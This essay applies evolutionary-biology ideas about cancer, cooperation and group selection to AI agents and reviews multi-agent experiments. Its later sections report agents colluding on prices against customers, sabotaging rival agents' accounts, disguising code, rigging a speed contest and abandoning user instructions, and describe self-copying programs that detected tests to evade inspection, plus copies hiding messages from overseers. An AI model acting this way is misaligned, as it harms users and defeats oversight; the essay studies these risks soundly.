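Elephants have other protections, such as faster DNA repair. It isn't certain how rarely they get cancer. One study found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, while estimates for Asian elephants range from 0.4% to 14.6%. Bowhead whales seem to rely on a different defence. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses research on their cells, which need fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous but are better at repairing their DNA.

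### How tumours get past the defences

When the immune system kills tumour cells, it selects for those that can avoid being killed. If immune cells recognise a tumour by one abnormal protein, a mutant that no longer displays the protein will survive, and its descendants may replace the rest. The eggs of anarchic honeybees escape policing in a similar way, by resembling the queen's. Other tumours display PD-L1, a protein that normally protects healthy tissue by switching off attacking immune cells. Drugs that block this signal have produced long remissions in some patients, so their immune cells were evidently able to attack the tumour all along. Tumours can even benefit from an immune attack, since the inflammation it causes often helps them grow.

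Treatment selects among cells in the same way. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and one in a million, or 1,000, already resist a drug. If the drug kills all but one in a million of the others, about 1,000 of those survive too. Half of the remaining cells are then resistant, so the drug will work much less well if the tumour grows back. Some oncologists have therefore tested "adaptive therapy", in which they pause treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive to compete with the resistant ones. This doesn't eliminate the tumour, but may keep it under control for longer.

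Defectors may also begin to cooperate with one another. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that selection among clusters of tumour cells could favour those whose members make growth factors or attract blood vessels for the whole cluster. Some cells might stop dividing and support others that keep dividing. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, an advanced tumour can become a collective whose reproductive interests conflict with those of the body.

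A few cancers outlive the body they began in. Besides the one in Tasmanian devils, Howe and colleagues list transmissible cancers in dogs and clams. The dog cancer spreads mainly through mating and is thousands of years old. Selection can act on these lineages through one host after another, so they escape the limits that normally keep cancers simple, and some have evolved ways to avoid the host's defences.

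### How much conflict remains in animals

Biologists base much of what they expect of animals on mice, fruit flies and a few other laboratory species that start from one cell and set their reproductive cells apart early. Howe and colleagues point out that many animals do neither. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, usually reproduces by growing a new individual as a bud, which starts with many cells. Some flatworms reproduce by splitting in two. Sponges, *Hydra* and flatworms also keep stem cells throughout life that can produce either body cells or reproductive cells.

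There is little sign of selfish cell lines in animals that reproduce by splitting, though in theory they should flourish there. Some flatworm strains have reproduced only by splitting for decades in the laboratory, and they seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. Individuals from asexual populations do carry more varied mitochondrial DNA. That gives selection more variation to act on, but it doesn't show that any of their cells are defecting.

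Apart from cancer, Howe and colleagues know of only one case in animals where some cells clearly live off the body that others build. It occurs in *Botryllus*, a sea squirt whose colonies can fuse. After fusion, some strains are found only in the blood-borne stem cells and the reproductive organs, and contribute nothing to the rest of the body. The colonies that fuse have different genes, so we can learn little from this about what happens within a clone.

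In a subtler conflict in humans, some mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm multiply faster, so the mutations become more common in a man's sperm as he ages. A child conceived from a sperm with such a mutation carries it in every cell, which causes a developmental disorder. The bottleneck exposes the mutation to selection in the next generation, but it doesn't stop it from spreading among the father's stem cells.

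Cells can compete without being in conflict. In a developing fruit fly, healthier cells divide and replace weaker ones, which die. Because the cells are clones, the losers' genes also benefit when the best cells build the fly.

Howe and colleagues conclude that the potential for conflict is normal in animals, although open conflict seems rare. Occasional bottlenecks may be enough to prevent it, since many animals that bud or split also reproduce sexually from time to time. Biologists may also have underestimated how well tissue structure and the immune system suppress conflict. Howe and colleagues doubt, however, that such enforcement alone could have worked well enough for bodies to evolve in the first place. Too few studies have followed cell lines through long periods without a bottleneck to show which explanation is right.

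### Defectors or disconnected cells?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, describes cancer as a breakdown in communication between cells. Cells in a body exchange chemical and electrical signals, some of them through channels that join neighbouring cells. In his view, these signals allow cells to pursue goals that no single cell could, such as building an organ of the right size and shape. A cell that loses the signals goes back to living like a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its environment. Levin argues that such a cell is no more selfish than a normal one, but that its "self" has shrunk from an organ to a cell. He therefore thinks treatment should try to reconnect the cell instead of killing it.

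Levin's laboratory found its best evidence in frogs. He and Brook Chernet put cancer-causing genes into frog embryos, which developed tumour-like growths. When they also changed the voltage across the cells' membranes, fewer growths formed, although the cells still had the harmful genes. In other tadpoles, his group disturbed the voltage without adding a cancer gene, and pigment cells multiplied and invaded other tissues. Similarly, Aktipis and colleagues report that in red algae, a group of seaweeds, normal algae can often regrow from a disorganised, tumour-like mass.

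These results show that signals can start or restrain cancer-like growth, but they don't rule out defection, which doesn't require a selfish motive. If losing its signals makes a cell divide faster, and its descendants inherit the loss, selection will favour that line whether or not a mutation caused the loss.

The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict after reconnection. Suppose researchers restored the signals in a tumour, left its mutations in place and followed the cells for many generations. If Levin is right that lost signals are the main problem, most of the cells should behave normally again for as long as the signals last. If selection among defectors is driving the tumour, any cells that can't respond to the signals should outgrow the others, and the tumour should return with new mutations that block the signals. It would also help to know whether cells in very early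 tumours lose contact with their neighbours before or after they acquire cancer-causing mutations.

Doctors have done something close to the first experiment when treating acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer whose cells fail to mature. A drug related to vitamin A makes them mature, and many patients go into remission without the drug killing the cells directly. When doctors used it alone, the leukaemia usually returned, and in some patients the returning cells had new mutations that stopped the drug from binding. Restoring a signal worked, as Levin's account would predict, but the treatment also selected for cells that could no longer receive the signal. Most patients now recover because doctors combine the drug with arsenic or chemotherapy.

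## What AI agents inherit, share and compete over

Biologists studying an evolutionary transition can usually identify the parents and offspring. Cells divide into new cells, colonies found new colonies, and the offspring resemble their parents because they inherit genes. With AI agents, it isn't obvious what the parents and offspring would be.

### Candidates for the individual

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit compares this difficulty to one about trees. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that you can chop it down and the others stay standing, but the whole grove is also a single organism.

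Kulveit thinks individuality in AI is at least as strange. "The AI" might mean one conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, a family of models that keeps its name and manner through many updates, or the character a model plays. Teams of agents and firms that use them might also count as individuals.

| Candidate | What it could pass on | How it usually gets a successor |
|---|---|---|
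| A single run | Its record of the task and any notes it saved | An operator copies or restarts it |
| A set of weights | All of its numbers, exactly or with changes from more training | A developer copies or retrains it |
| A persona | A name, a manner and values | A developer gives another model the same instructions, or trains it on example conversations |
| A team | Its roles, instructions and shared notes | An operator sets up another team from the same template |
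| A firm that uses agents | Its routines, records and agents' settings | Its owners start a new business and copy them across |

These candidates don't nest inside one another like cells in a body. The same weights can support a polite assistant called Claude and, in Kulveit's example, a sneaky one called Fraud. A persona can also move to different weights if someone trains another model on enough of its conversations. Some traits have spread between models unintentionally. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* describes how models came to rely partly on earlier models' outputs to work out how an AI assistant behaves, and how some later assistants wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT.

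There is some evidence that a model's behaviour towards "itself" depends more on its persona than on its weights. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models instructions saying they were a different company's model. The models then tended to prefer the identity they had been given, and the preference was stronger when they were more confident of that false identity. The effect was clearest when the false name was Claude, so the models may already have preferred Claude. If the result holds generally, two copies of a model with different personas might not treat each other as the same agent.

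Kulveit's last candidate is all current AI systems together. Companies train them in similar ways on overlapping data, and the same adversarial inputs often work on several of them. He compares them to European colonisers, who reshaped continents through shared assumptions and incentives, often without explicit coordination. These similarities are a reason to expect different models to behave alike. But the group has no boundary and no offspring, so it is the weakest candidate for a unit of selection.

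Inheritance is easy for AI. A new team that starts from one file goes through a bottleneck as narrow as a fertilised egg. AI systems can also inherit what their predecessors learned, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI could pass on such acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. But inheriting acquired traits weakens the bottleneck. For example, if an agent writes a harmful instruction into the team's shared notes, restarting every agent from clean weights won't remove it, because the new agents will read the same notes.

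### Do copies have the same interests?

Copies of a model can have different goals even though they resemble the cells of a young body, as a simple example shows.

Suppose two agents run on identical weights, and each can help the other with its work. An agent that helps loses 3 points, and the other agent gains 5. If both help, each ends up 2 points better off than if neither does. An agent's interest here means the reward its training pushes it to obtain.

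| What the developer rewards | Effect of helping on the helper's reward | Does training favour helping? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own points | −3 | No |
| The agent's lead over the other (a simple form of ranking) | −3 − 5 = −8 | No |
| The team's total points | −3 + 5 = +2 | Yes |

More generally, suppose the reward is an agent's own points plus a fraction $s$ of the other agent's points. Training favours helping when

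$5s > 3$

so $s$ must be more than 0.6. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with $s$ in place of relatedness. But the developer chooses $s$, and can choose any value for copies or for strangers. Two agents from rival companies that share a reward have more of an interest in common than two copies competing for first place.

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* separates several properties that people often treat as one, including shared weights, shared context, shared memory and shared reward. One model could play the red, blue and green players in a game, with a separate reward for each colour. Red would then play for its own reward, even though the same weights also produce green's moves. Conversely, a developer could have Claude and GPT, which have different weights, take turns writing one answer and train them as a single player with one reward.

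Shared weights still matter because they make agents behave similarly. Copies may find it easier to settle on the same plan without discussing it, or to hide messages that only another copy would notice. This can help them pursue a common interest if they have one.

Similarity might create cooperation between copies that developers reward separately. Kulveit suggests picking up a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fight. A real fight is hard because whatever controls the right hand knows what the left is about to do. An agent might likewise reason that its copy is in the same position and will make the same choice. Let $q$ be the probability that it does, and suppose an agent that helps loses 3 points and gives the other 5. The agent expects $5q-3$ points if it helps and $5(1-q)$ if it doesn't, so helping looks better when $q$ is more than 0.8. If the copies are certain to choose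 alike, each gets 2 points when they help and nothing when they don't.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The reasoning also gets weaker as the copies read different files and receive different instructions, because they are less sure to make the same choice. And it gives no reason to help when each agent is rewarded for its lead over the other, because if both help, neither gains a lead. Experiments are needed to find out what agents actually do in such games, and a trained agent may act on habits from training even when nobody is rewarding it.

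Rewarding the whole team makes each agent's contribution harder to detect. One agent's help still adds 2 points to the total in a team of a thousand, but the total also varies with the other agents' scores. If those scores vary independently, detecting the same 2 points takes about a hundred times as many trials in a team of a thousand as in a team of ten. *Different senses* notes that training on a joint result is less efficient than rewarding each contribution, although a developer may have no good way to work out who contributed what.

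### Selection by the cage

Besides rewarding agents, a developer can compare several versions of a model and keep the best. If one version always helps and another never does, the helper in a mixed pair loses 3 points and the other gains 5, so a developer who compares individual scores will keep the version that doesn't help. If each version works only with its own copies, the helpers get 2 points each and the others get nothing, so the developer will keep the helpers. Identical weights do matter here, because they put all the helpers in one group and all the non-helpers in another.

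Animal breeders have tried selecting hens by how their group performs. A hen that lays many eggs in a shared cage may do so partly by bullying the others, so breeding from the best layers can produce more aggressive birds. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment with White Leghorns that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that each cage held nine birds.

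| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed, over the year | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, the hens in shared cages survived about as well as unselected hens that lived alone, 9.1% of which died. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer, which alone would have raised the yearly total to about 181 if the rate of laying had stayed at 0.52. Muir thought farmers might no longer need to trim these hens' beaks.

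The hens that Muir used for comparison lived alone, so his figures don't show how breeding from individual layers would have turned out. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* provides better evidence, from a later experiment with quail. When breeders selected birds only for the genes that affected their own growth, weight did not increase and deaths rose. When the breeders also counted each bird's effect on its cage-mates, weight increased. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, then compared quail housed with relatives and quail housed at random. Selection raised weight ten times as fast among the relatives (1.30 g against 0.13 g per round of selection), and fewer of them died (6.6% against 8.5%). Relatedness isn't always necessary, though, because selecting whole groups of flour beetles changed population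 size in experiments where the groups had formed at random.

A set of copies tested together is like a cage of very closely related hens, so selecting whole teams could quickly change how AI agents treat one another. A company selects whole teams when it rents them and renews the ones that finish their work. A company that compares individual agents by output is selecting the way breeders did when they produced aggressive hens.

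Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which selection acts mainly on individual agents. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. An agent's score largely determines whether it has modified descendants. The score rewards good code from a single agent and doesn't depend on how that agent affects others.

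Selection continues after a developer releases a model. Boudry quotes an argument by Müller and colleagues that firms may select for docile systems, while social platforms select for engagement and attackers select for skill at attacking. Markets may also favour the first product to arrive over the safest one. These pressures can act on single agents, teams or whole firms, depending on what customers buy and copy.

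Even successful selection of groups would leave them far from being higher-level units with their own interests. Muir's hens got on better with one another, but their groups did not reproduce as groups. The breeder decided what counted as success and set up each new group. Agents trained on their joint score would come to share an interest in that score, which may not quite measure what the developer wanted. If the score depends on a report the team writes about itself, an agent can raise it by fixing a teammate's mistake or by leaving the mistake out of the report.

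### Joining parts without selecting wholes

Selection can act on whole groups only if groups already exist, which is a problem for any theory of transitions. Groups seem to need well-organised members before selection can act on them as units, but the usual explanation for that organisation is selection on groups. Rainey's pond avoids this problem because its reeds happen to divide the microbes into groups.

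In *Design for an Individual*, Watson and colleagues (2022) propose another way around it, based on how neural networks learn. They first ask what the parts must be like if the whole is to be more than their sum. Suppose a job needs one agent to write code and one to test it. Each agent should write if the other is testing and test if the other is writing, so neither role is best in itself. The pair succeeds only if their roles differ, which is a property of the pair rather than of either agent.

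The parts of a higher-level unit have to do different things, but if some of them reproduce more than others as a result, selection will change their proportions. Watson and colleagues think that the parts must be flexible. Cells in a body have the same genes and take on different jobs according to the signals around them. Parts with different genes, such as chromosomes, can instead reproduce in step. Copies of an AI model are already flexible in the way cells are, since copies with the same weights can write or test depending on their instructions and on what the other agents are doing.

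Learning could organise such parts without anyone rewarding the whole. In Hebbian learning, a connection between two units changes to suit whatever state the units are in. If each unit's state $x$ is either +1 or −1, the change in the connection between units $i$ and $j$ is

$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, x_i x_j$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The connection strengthens when the two states match and weakens when they differ. Because +1 with +1 and −1 with −1 give the same product, the network learns that the units should match, and not merely that both should be +1. It can therefore favour combinations it has never been in.

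When the network is repeatedly disturbed and left to settle, it usually reaches a state that satisfies some of its constraints and violates others. Slow Hebbian learning makes it more likely to settle into states it has already visited, and also into new states that share their patterns. Some of these new states satisfy more of the constraints than any state the network had reached before. The network receives no signal about its overall performance.

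Watson and colleagues argue that natural selection can do the same when individuals vary in how they relate to others. In one of their examples, a simulated ecosystem represents a Sudoku puzzle. Each species stands for a number in a particular square, and two species compete strongly if having both would break a rule, for instance by putting two sixes in one row. At first the ecosystem settled into poor solutions. Selection then acted only on individuals, through traits that changed how strongly they affected other species. Under some conditions, the ecosystem later settled into much better solutions and could often solve puzzles that people find very hard.

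AI agents that keep notes about one another could conceivably do something similar. If each agent relied a little more on whichever partners made its last job easier, and the jobs kept changing, a stable division of labour might form without anyone designing it or grading the team's results. This is an extrapolation from simulated species, and agents might just as easily settle into arrangements that suit each of them but work badly overall. The simulation also produced good results only with repeated disturbances and slowly changing relationships.

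Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the ecosystem in their model became better organised but never began to reproduce as a unit, and that its species remained separate units of selection. They suspect that a real transition needs several layers of interaction, like those in a deep neural network, because a single layer can't compute a rule such as "exactly one of us should write". Their models are therefore better evidence that a group could come to act as one agent than that it could become a Darwinian individual.

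### People and AI as one individual

Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans could become parts of a new evolutionary individual coordinated by AI (*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025, summarised by the Santa Fe Institute). AI increasingly shapes what people think and do, while people shape AI. As each comes to depend on the other, selection might start to act on the two together.

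Any such combination would have to reproduce. Rainey (2023) described the difficulty in the magazine *Max Planck Research*: "Humans are already Darwinian, but AIs are not." His solution was for society to require parents to pass a copy of their personal AI to each child. Each pair of human and AI would then have offspring that resembled it, and pairs that raised more children would leave more copies. The AI would not need to be able to reproduce by itself. Something similar already happens when children get their parents' old phones with the apps and data still on them.

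*Autogenic transitions in individuality* sets out three routes by which humans and AI might become more closely joined.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Could the combination become an individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems change the conditions in which people live and have children | No | Not without some further way for the combination to reproduce |
| AI lineages reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people | Yes | Yes, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
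| Children inherit AI from their parents | Only through the human family | Yes, and Rainey considers this the clearest case |

The inherited AI is his main example of a transition from within a lineage, because people made the new part themselves. He thinks we could easily overlook such a transition, since the new part would look like just a tool for most of it.

Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control. In the complex cell, the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, which descends from the other microbe. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and having invented AI would not protect them.

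One weakness of the inheritance route is that people replace their AI systems far more often than once a generation. Rainey expects devices and operating systems to change quickly, and says that only what the AI has learned about living with people must be passed on. But for selection to act on that learning, differences between families' AI systems would have to survive all those replacements and affect how many children people had. Nobody has shown that either happens. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology says that Rainey's paper sets out how we could recognise such a transition but does not predict one.

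Businesses already vary and compete, but they rarely produce new businesses that closely resemble them, because training staff and transferring know-how is expensive. Schönfeldt argues in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that AI agents could remove this obstacle. The agents would learn how a firm works from the people in it. The owners would then copy the agents to a new site, and hire and train new people to work with them. The new firm would inherit much of the old one's structure and knowledge, and firms that couldn't gather enough resources wouldn't be copied.

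Rainey argues that if the market favoured firms that copied themselves reliably, those firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the routines in the AI. The firm's reproductive interest could then diverge from its employees' welfare, and also from its owners' profits if the types of firm that spread fastest weren't the most profitable.

Schönfeldt's results are theoretical, and he calls them preliminary. A good test of reproduction would be whether the copies become independent. A chain that opens a hundred identical branches under one head office has grown, but it has reproduced only if the branches can succeed or fail separately and can open branches of their own. A head office has good reasons to prevent this, since an independent branch would compete with it.

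### The objection that agents don't reproduce

Boudry's main objection, which applies to all these proposals, is that AI is domesticated, like a dog or a maize plant. AI systems don't reproduce by themselves. People design them, choose which versions to keep and decide how many copies to run.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a gene has interests because what it does affects how many copies of it there will be. When a deployed model deceives someone, he argues, its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works, so the deception serves no interest of the model's.

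Müller and colleagues reply that human control of AI is already loose. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then decide which versions spread. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, which made them more varied but not wild.

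Müller and colleagues' better reply is their warning that a system's behaviour can mislead its breeders. Rainey describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with small programs that copied themselves and mutated. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he moved each mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Soon some mutants could detect the test environment and paused their copying there, so they passed the test and then went back to copying quickly. Today's agents generally don't reproduce by themselves as these programs did, but the failure came from the test, so a developer who keeps whichever agents pass an inspection could make the same mistake.

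The objection also has limits, because people controlled all of the breeding of Muir's hens, and selecting whole cages still changed how the hens behaved towards one another within a few generations. Human control therefore doesn't prevent selection on groups of agents. But it does mean that the groups have no reproductive interest of their own as long as people decide which ones to copy and can stop copying them.

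The objection is much weaker against collective agency, which doesn't require descendants. Boudry doubts that AI systems have unified goals, and thinks people who expect them to are projecting the drives of evolved animals onto software. His doubt about unified goals is a claim about behaviour, so evidence from real groups of agents can count against it.

People could also measure whether agents are reproducing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess the whole system around a model and to set thresholds for when that system counts as able to evolve. For a team of agents, an inspector could check how many new copies started without a person's approval, whether changes in one copy passed to the next, and whether those changes affected how many copies followed.

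## Experiments on cooperation and defection among AI agents

Cooperation among AI agents is easier to test than reproduction, because researchers can give a group of agents a task or a game, change one condition at a time and record what each agent does. The results so far depend heavily on the model, and agents that agree with one another don't necessarily achieve much together.

### Claude agents with a common task

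Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The researchers gave them identical instructions and a shared forum, and asked them to check one another's findings. The group, running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and produced 27 million tokens (fragments of words). Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of the code found 21 flaws and produced 6.5 million tokens.

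The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but roughly half of the group's finds were outside the sections the separate agents had to search. Inside those sections, the two did about equally well, so much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to search. Its members did divide the work without being told to, building their own tools and specialising in particular types of flaw.

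In that task, one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Building a computer game is harder because the parts have to fit together. The researchers gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game, using five models. Groups of 80 agents on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly by keeping out of one another's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

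The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups avoided conflict by not depending on one another. On Queller and Strassmann's chart of cooperation and conflict, this moves them towards simple groups, which have little of either, rather than towards organisms.

Agents can also fail to combine what they know, even when they share the same aims. In another experiment, groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four members favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence for the right one was in facts known to only one member each. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

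### Copies in conflict

Other experiments gave each agent an aim of its own. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. In both cases, the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense. Price matching can keep such an arrangement stable without further punishment, since a seller that cuts its price gains little if the others follow at once.

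Similarity did not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects, the agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. In theory, copies that expect to make the same choice have a reason to cooperate. These agents were similar enough for that reasoning to apply, but they did not act on it.

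A shared job queue led to a worse failure. Agents competing for limited computing capacity wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Any one agent's program might have done little harm alone, but nothing stopped the other agents from writing similar programs.

The most severe conflict came from the software project with incompatible instructions. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. This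 somewhat resembles the corrupt policing seen in some insects, since each agent was making room for its own work.

The outcomes of the conflicts varied greatly by model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent had first won by force and then reversed its actions. Anthropic therefore warns that more capable models are not simply more cooperative, because they can also take forceful action faster.

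In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In doing so, they defected against their users but kept an agreement with the group. The group had also decided by speed, a standard no user had set. This falls well short of the group having a lasting goal of its own, which would require it to keep pursuing speed when circumstances changed.

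### Paying to punish free-riders

Agents can police one another only if they can tell who is defecting. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could detect this only by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

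Economists study punishment with the public-goods game. Each player receives some tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains most by keeping its tokens and taking a share of what the others put in. People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the game goes on. Contributions tend to recover if players can pay to punish free-riders.

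Early work on language models left out punishment. In the 2024 simulation GovSim, agents took from a shared resource, and smaller models regularly used it up. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), who cite GovSim in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, wanted to know whether agents would spend their own tokens to prevent such an outcome.

The game had seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven shared one pot, each contributed token returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. But if everyone contributed everything, each got back 32 tokens instead of keeping 20. In every round, the agents chose between a group without sanctions and one in which members could reward or punish one another. Spending one token on a reward gave another member one token, and spending one on punishment took three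 tokens from another member.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
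| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |

The last four rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the ordinary models. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero, while Llama's stayed high to the end. At medium effort, however, o3-mini never free-rode by this measure and gave about the same middling amount each round. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, so most of the evidence that reasoning leads to free-riding comes from o1-mini.

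All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people in the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues copied punished 1.66 times for each reward. The agents that punished most also lost tokens by it. The o3-mini group at high effort earned about 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Contributions add to the group's total and rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed more tokens than contributions created.

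We can't tell from these results whether sanctions caused cooperation, because the agents chose which group to join. Models that tend to contribute may also tend to join the sanctioning group. The experimenters also gave the agents new labels every round, so no agent could earn a reputation or remember who had cheated.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the same contribution game with and without punishment. Groups of four agents played for ten rounds, and Teo tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. Among people, punishment raises contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the agents, it lowered them at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 15.6 to 13.6.

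One reason may be that the agents often punished the wrong members. At three of the six sizes, those that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model punished low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5. Teo found more generally that the agents barely adjusted to what happened during a game. If that is right, even well-aimed punishment would have done little to change how the punished agents behaved.

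The agents may have been recalling textbook game theory. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents in groups where cooperation collapsed often cited game theory to justify themselves. In line with the theory, Teo's agents contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but contrary to it, they didn't contribute less when told that a round was the last. Teo also describes a benchmark of 25 models, by Affonso, in which models did defect in the last round and the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least. Results from one family of older models are therefore a poor guide to how other models behave.

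In worker policing and Frank's models, selection makes successful behaviour spread, but neither public-goods experiment copied the agents that did well or removed those that did badly. The experiments tested whether an agent responds to punishment within 10 or 15 rounds. A punishment that failed to change an agent's behaviour in that time might still work if a developer used the scores to decide which agents to keep.

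### Agreement in large groups

Agents can reach agreement without punishment, reward or a common task. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents did not remember earlier rounds and were not told to agree. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

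For nearly all the models, one formula described how the agents chose. If $m$ is the share of agents that favour the first opinion minus the share that favour the second, the probability of choosing the first is

$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$

The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents favour the first opinion, so that $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the next agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, which keeps the majority the same size. With $\beta = 3$, the figure is 77%, and the majority grows. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another.

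A group of $N$ agents can become unanimous in a reasonable time only if $\beta$, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, is at least about half the natural logarithm of $N$. That is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, $\beta$ also falls as the group gets larger, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their preprint includes only one full run with 1,000 agents, which used GPT-4 Turbo. They inferred the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result from how strongly its agents followed the majority.

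*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit has more to do with how models read than with how they interact. A model can easily see a majority of 75 to 25 in a long list of opinions, but it may miss one of 52 to 48. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models' performance on simple counting tasks hardly changed with the length of the list, which counts against this explanation. Showing agents the totals instead of the list would be a good test. If that removed the limit, a developer could get thousands of agents to agree by adding one line of text with the totals.

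The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Interviewed for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo warned that individually well-behaved agents could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. His experiment doesn't show this, since neither option was harmful and agents might resist one that was. He also said the experiment showed only "a basic ingredient" of working together. The agents' agreement on a meaningless choice served no goal, so it isn't evidence of collective agency.

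Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had 1.6 million registered accounts. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* that 93.5% of posts on the platform received no reply. When discussions did start, a few very active accounts dominated them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how equally group members take part, Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face contacts among 403 people at an event.

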